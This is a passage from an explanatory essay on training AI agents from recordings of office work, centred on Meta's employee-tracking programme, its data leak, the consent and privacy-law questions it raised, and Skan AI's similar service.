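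Neither company's instructions include a success rate. The results in *Work2Skill* are the closest guide, although that system is different and its demonstrations had no narration. With skills, its best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 50% of the demonstrated everyday tasks and 55% of the altered ones. On the OSWorld-Verified tasks, it completed 79% with skills and 78% without. An agent that fails this often needs someone to check its work. Codex's skills include a check of the result, but if that check is based on a recording of a small payment, it may confirm only that the money went out. It would then pass an $8,000 payment that should have gone to the manager.

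## Recording employees to train agents

A Record & Replay user chooses one task, performs it for the recorder and can explain it afterwards. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would collect traces of its US employees' ordinary work, without asking them to demonstrate or explain anything. Meta told staff in an internal memo that they could improve its models "simply by doing their daily work", according to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026).

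### What Meta collected, and for what

The software, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and takes occasional screenshots. According to the memo, its purpose was to improve Meta's models at basic parts of using a computer that they still struggled with, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

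Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a more ambitious plan in a separate memo. Agents would do most of the work while employees directed and reviewed them, and the agents would learn from the times when employees felt they had to step in. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that MCI's data would be among the inputs.

These aims need different data. A model can learn how dropdown menus work from almost anyone's clicks, whatever the menus contain. To take over someone's job, it has to learn which item to choose, so it needs the content of the screen.

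Meta's statements about content are hard to reconcile. A spokesman told Reuters journalists Paul and Sterling that MCI focused on how people interact with computers, not on what their screens show. But Common Dreams (2026) quotes a leaked recording of a staff meeting on 30 April, in which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was using the data "to feed a very large amount of content into the AI model". Turner reports in *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool* that Zuckerberg also told staff Meta stripped out content as far as possible.

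By late May, MCI was collecting data from more than 200 apps and websites, including the text of emails and direct messages. One employee analysed its log files with Anthropic's Claude and concluded that MCI also recorded code changes, web addresses and anything people copied and pasted. She thought this was enough to build an AI "that knows which dropdown to click" and what to do next. Paul and Sterling report that colleagues replicated her analysis. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about them.

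At first, employees could not opt out on their work laptops. More than 1,000 of them had signed a petition against the programme by the time Meta began laying off about 8,000 people on 20 May, and the petition later passed 1,800 signatures. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Some staff, including those who handle sensitive material, could also request an exemption. Bosworth later described the pause as "infinite", which doesn't match the 30-minute limit in the memo.

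### The data leak, and whether any model learned from the data

On 18 June, Meta found that employees throughout the company could open data from MCI. A first patch failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*, and Meta announced on 22 June that it was pausing the programme. Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, lists private conversations, performance data and full prompts among the exposed material. An employee pointed out that thousands of people had looked at their own tax and medical information on their work computers.

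Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. In The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, Bosworth said that only a handful of people could reach the data, but that a researcher working with it had put a transformed version in the wrong place. Both accounts could be true, because restricting access to the original data doesn't restrict access to copies that researchers make from it.

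The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and Meta said taking part would be optional if it resumed. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), a timeline dated 28 October, lists no later change.

Meta has not publicly confirmed whether it trained a model on the data. Zuckerberg spoke in April as if training had already begun. Bosworth's remark about a researcher "working downstream" shows that somebody was processing the data, but not that a model was trained on it. Business Standard reports that Meta has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained any models on it, and Token Runner takes no position because the accounts conflict. Meta has published no result comparable to the tests of Task Model Induction or *Work2Skill*, so its programme is useful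 evidence about collecting traces but not about how much an agent can learn from them.

### Skan AI's version

Skan AI sells a service that records office staff and builds agents to do the same work. According to *Skan AI raises $63m to watch staff so agents can copy them* (Dina, 2026), the software takes screenshots on employees' computers and processes them there. The company says the images never leave the machine. The software sends on a record of which applications people used, how long each process took, the order of the steps and the "decision paths", with a code in place of each person's name.

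Skan says its customers include seven of the ten biggest US banks. At one bank, it says it observed 1,500 finance staff switch between contexts 11.2 million times, or about 7,500 times each. It also says that agents built from these observations cut the cost per transaction by 32%, raised throughput by 41% and save $18 million a year. Even if Skan's figures are right, cost and throughput don't show whether the agents handle exceptions correctly, or how much the bank's staff had to explain to the people who built them.

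### What continuous recording supplies in bulk

Suppose the clerk's company records everyone in its accounts department for a year. An agent needs several things from those recordings to learn the structure of the work, and some of them take no extra effort to collect.

Training an agent this way requires recording actions as well as screens, because some actions don't change what the screen shows afterward. If a clerk puts a payment on hold and immediately undoes it with a keyboard shortcut, the screens before and after are identical, but her hesitation may be a clue to a condition for holding payments. Systems that learned from online videos had to guess the clicks, whereas MCI logs clicks and keystrokes directly. A log of this kind made NAPsack's descriptions noticeably more accurate.

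The agent also needs to see several people do the same task, or it can't separate one person's habits from the requirements of the job. If one clerk saves a second copy of every invoice and her four colleagues don't, this is probably just her habit. If all five do, it is more likely to be a rule, although they may have picked up the habit from the same trainer.

This comparison works only if the system can tell the five clerks apart. Meta said it would separate MCI's data from information that identifies employees. If that removes every link between one person's recordings, five clerks who each save one copy look the same as one clerk who saves five copies. Skan's codes avoid this problem if each person keeps the same code, but keeping the same code also makes it easier to work out who that person is.

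Recent data matter because offices change their rules. Suppose the company raises the clerk's limit from $5,000 to $7,500 on 1 July, and 20 invoices between those amounts arrive each month. At the end of August, the past year's recordings contain 200 such invoices that clerks referred and 40 that they paid. An agent that learned from every example equally would still refer a $6,000 invoice 83% of the time. Continuous recording captures the new practice from the first day, so the agent's designers only have to give recent examples more weight. Meta's recordings stop in June, so they are going out of date.

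### Rare cases and later corrections

Bosworth gave a technical reason for letting more employees opt out. He said MCI was gathering too much repetitive data, and "variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing". An agent learns little more from a thousand recordings of someone paying a small invoice than from the first few.

More recording does help with rare cases, provided they come up. Suppose 1% of invoices are unusual, split equally among twenty kinds, such as duplicates, invoices in foreign currencies and suppliers with new bank details. A thousand invoices would include about eight of these kinds on average. Ten thousand would have an 87% chance of including all twenty, and a large department can process that many fairly quickly.

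But one example of each kind isn't enough, because the agent also needs to see cases where the clerk made the other choice. If she phones a supplier to confirm its new bank details, the agent can't tell when a call is necessary until it also sees a change that she accepted without calling.

Pauses and exemptions systematically remove some rare cases from the recordings. An employee in human resources might let the software record routine requests for leave but pause it whenever somebody complains of harassment. An agent trained on her recordings would have no examples of these complaints, and recording her for longer wouldn't add any. The pause is still a sensible protection, but the agent shouldn't rely on those recordings to handle complaints.

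The agent also needs to learn how each case turned out, because many mistakes look fine when people make them. Suppose a clerk pays a forged invoice in March, and the real supplier asks for its money in May. The March recording shows an ordinary payment, so an agent that learns by copying will pay similar forgeries. If the company records everyone, it probably also recorded the May complaint on another employee's computer. Somebody then has to connect the two recordings, perhaps by the invoice number, if the privacy filter hasn't removed it.

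Corrections are easier to use when they are immediate, as they would be under Bosworth's plan for agents to learn from the moments when people step in. These corrections would show the agent what to do after its own mistakes, which DAgger learns by asking an expert. When a reviewer doesn't step in, the reason is as unclear as when a reader leaves a summary unedited.

### What recording does not supply at any volume

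Some of the information behind a decision, like the clerk's telephone calls, never appears on a screen. If a manager tells her in the corridor to hold all payments to Harlow Paper, screen recording will not capture the instruction. A microphone might, but it would be far more intrusive. She could also type a sentence about the instruction into a comment box.

Privacy filters can create the same gap by design. If Skan's software keeps the amount of each invoice on the clerk's computer, the central system can count how often she refers one but can't infer her $5,000 limit unless the software works it out before sending anything. Meta's promise to strip out content raises the same problem. An agent can learn to use a dropdown menu from filtered data, but the filter may remove the information people use to choose an item.

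Reasons are usually missing from the recordings too. If a clerk always pays one supplier ten days early, she may be doing it for a discount or to help a small firm that is short of cash, and the recordings look the same either way.

One important exception is that people sometimes write their reasons down. A colleague may have sent the clerk a message asking her to pay early because the supplier was short of money, and MCI would have captured that message. So the recordings most useful for learning why people do things also intrude most on their privacy, and on the privacy of whoever wrote to them.

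### Other people's messages

Recording an employee can also capture messages from people who may not have agreed to be recorded. Meta told its staff outside the United States that MCI would capture their chats and emails with any US colleague who had the tool enabled. Only the US colleague could pause it. If an employee in Dublin emailed her manager in California about having surgery, MCI would capture the message if the manager had the tool enabled and hadn't paused it.

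Meta also told employees that it couldn't look up or delete one person's records because MCI's data were separate from their identities. This separation protects employees only partly. A message that names someone and discusses her operation identifies her even if Meta has removed her account details, and she can't have it deleted.

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law does not limit the surveillance of workers, and that state laws require at most that employers tell workers about it in general terms. Meta recorded only US employees' computers. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, said that European law would probably prohibit such monitoring. Italy bans electronic monitoring of employees' productivity, and German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional circumstances, such as when they suspect a serious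 crime.

European law may still apply to the messages that Europeans send to US colleagues. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits an organisation's use of personal data for purposes other than the one it collected them for. Kleanthi Sardeli, of the privacy group NOYB, argues that employees' chats are for communicating at work, and that training an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. Meta told Ireland's data protection regulator that European employees' data and the content of screens were not part of the tool's "primary purpose". Paul and Sterling explain that the success of this defence may depend on whether the collection counts as incidental or as monitoring. Meta says it is committed to complying with the law.

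### Consent, and working in front of a recorder

Meta asked its US employees for consent. According to heise online's *After protests*, some repeatedly ignored the request and others found ways to disable the program in their device settings. Since the company had told them they couldn't opt out, employees who clicked "agree" may have done so only to get on with their work.

These reactions show that some people avoided the recorder, but not how the others behaved while it was running. They probably changed some of what they did. A clerk who usually checks only new suppliers' invoices against the original orders might start checking all of them. She might also phone a colleague about a doubtful invoice instead of sending a message, so the reason for her decision would no longer appear on the screen.

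In Ho and colleagues' grid experiments, people who knew that a partner would learn from them took detours to make the rules clearer. An employee who thinks her employer is watching wants to look careful instead, and her extra checks could teach the agent a procedure that nobody in the office normally follows. Zuckerberg's assurance that no human was looking at the recordings, and that Meta wouldn't use them to judge performance, might have reduced this effect if employees believed it, though the leak in June probably gave them less reason to.

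### The employer's case

Meta argues that agents can't learn to use office software without real examples of people using it. Zuckerberg added that the company's employees provided better examples than the contractors it could hire, because they were more intelligent on average. A less contentious reason to prefer employees is that they do the actual job, with its interruptions and difficult cases, while a contractor usually gets one tidy task with written instructions.

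Other sources of data also have problems. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, reports that OpenAI was said to have asked contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs, after removing anything confidential. A finished spreadsheet contains none of the steps that produced it, and a former employer may disagree with the contractor about what is confidential.

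Recording is also cheap. If 1,000 employees each work an eight-hour day, the company gets 8,000 hours of data for little more than the cost of storing and processing it. Token Runner cites a *60 Minutes* report that people who train AI models typically earn $20 to $200 an hour. At those rates, 8,000 hours of their time would cost between $160,000 and $1.6 million. But these trainers write tasks and grade answers, so their work includes some of the judgements that traces lack.

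An employer can reasonably add that it owns the computers and the work, and that it needs some record of how a job is done in case the only person who can do it leaves. These are good reasons to record the accounts software, but much weaker reasons to record a colleague's message about her health.

### Training a replacement

Meta's employees had reason to fear that they were training their replacements. In the same week that the company told them about the recording, it announced that it would lay off a tenth of its workforce, and it reassigned another 7,000 people to work on AI tools. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta had also explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, but cancelled a second round of layoffs when its agents did less than it had hoped. According to a Reuters report quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*,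 Zuckerberg called off planning for those cuts on the night of 19 May, with employees in "open revolt".

The agents' poor performance doesn't show whether agents can learn from recordings. Meta had announced MCI to its staff only about four weeks earlier, which is very little time to collect the data, train a model and deploy it.

Fear of replacement also limits what a company can learn. The company can install a recorder even if the clerk objects, but it needs her cooperation to learn why she pays one supplier early or why the electricity bill is an exception. If she expects the explanation to cost her the job, she has a reason to leave something out, and nobody may notice until the agent refers the electricity bill and the company pays it late. A company that wants explanations therefore has to offer something in return, such as extra pay or a promise about her job. Meta offered some protection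 to a smaller group. Common Dreams reports that employees who volunteered for the new team that would build AI tools from the recordings were exempt from the May layoffs.
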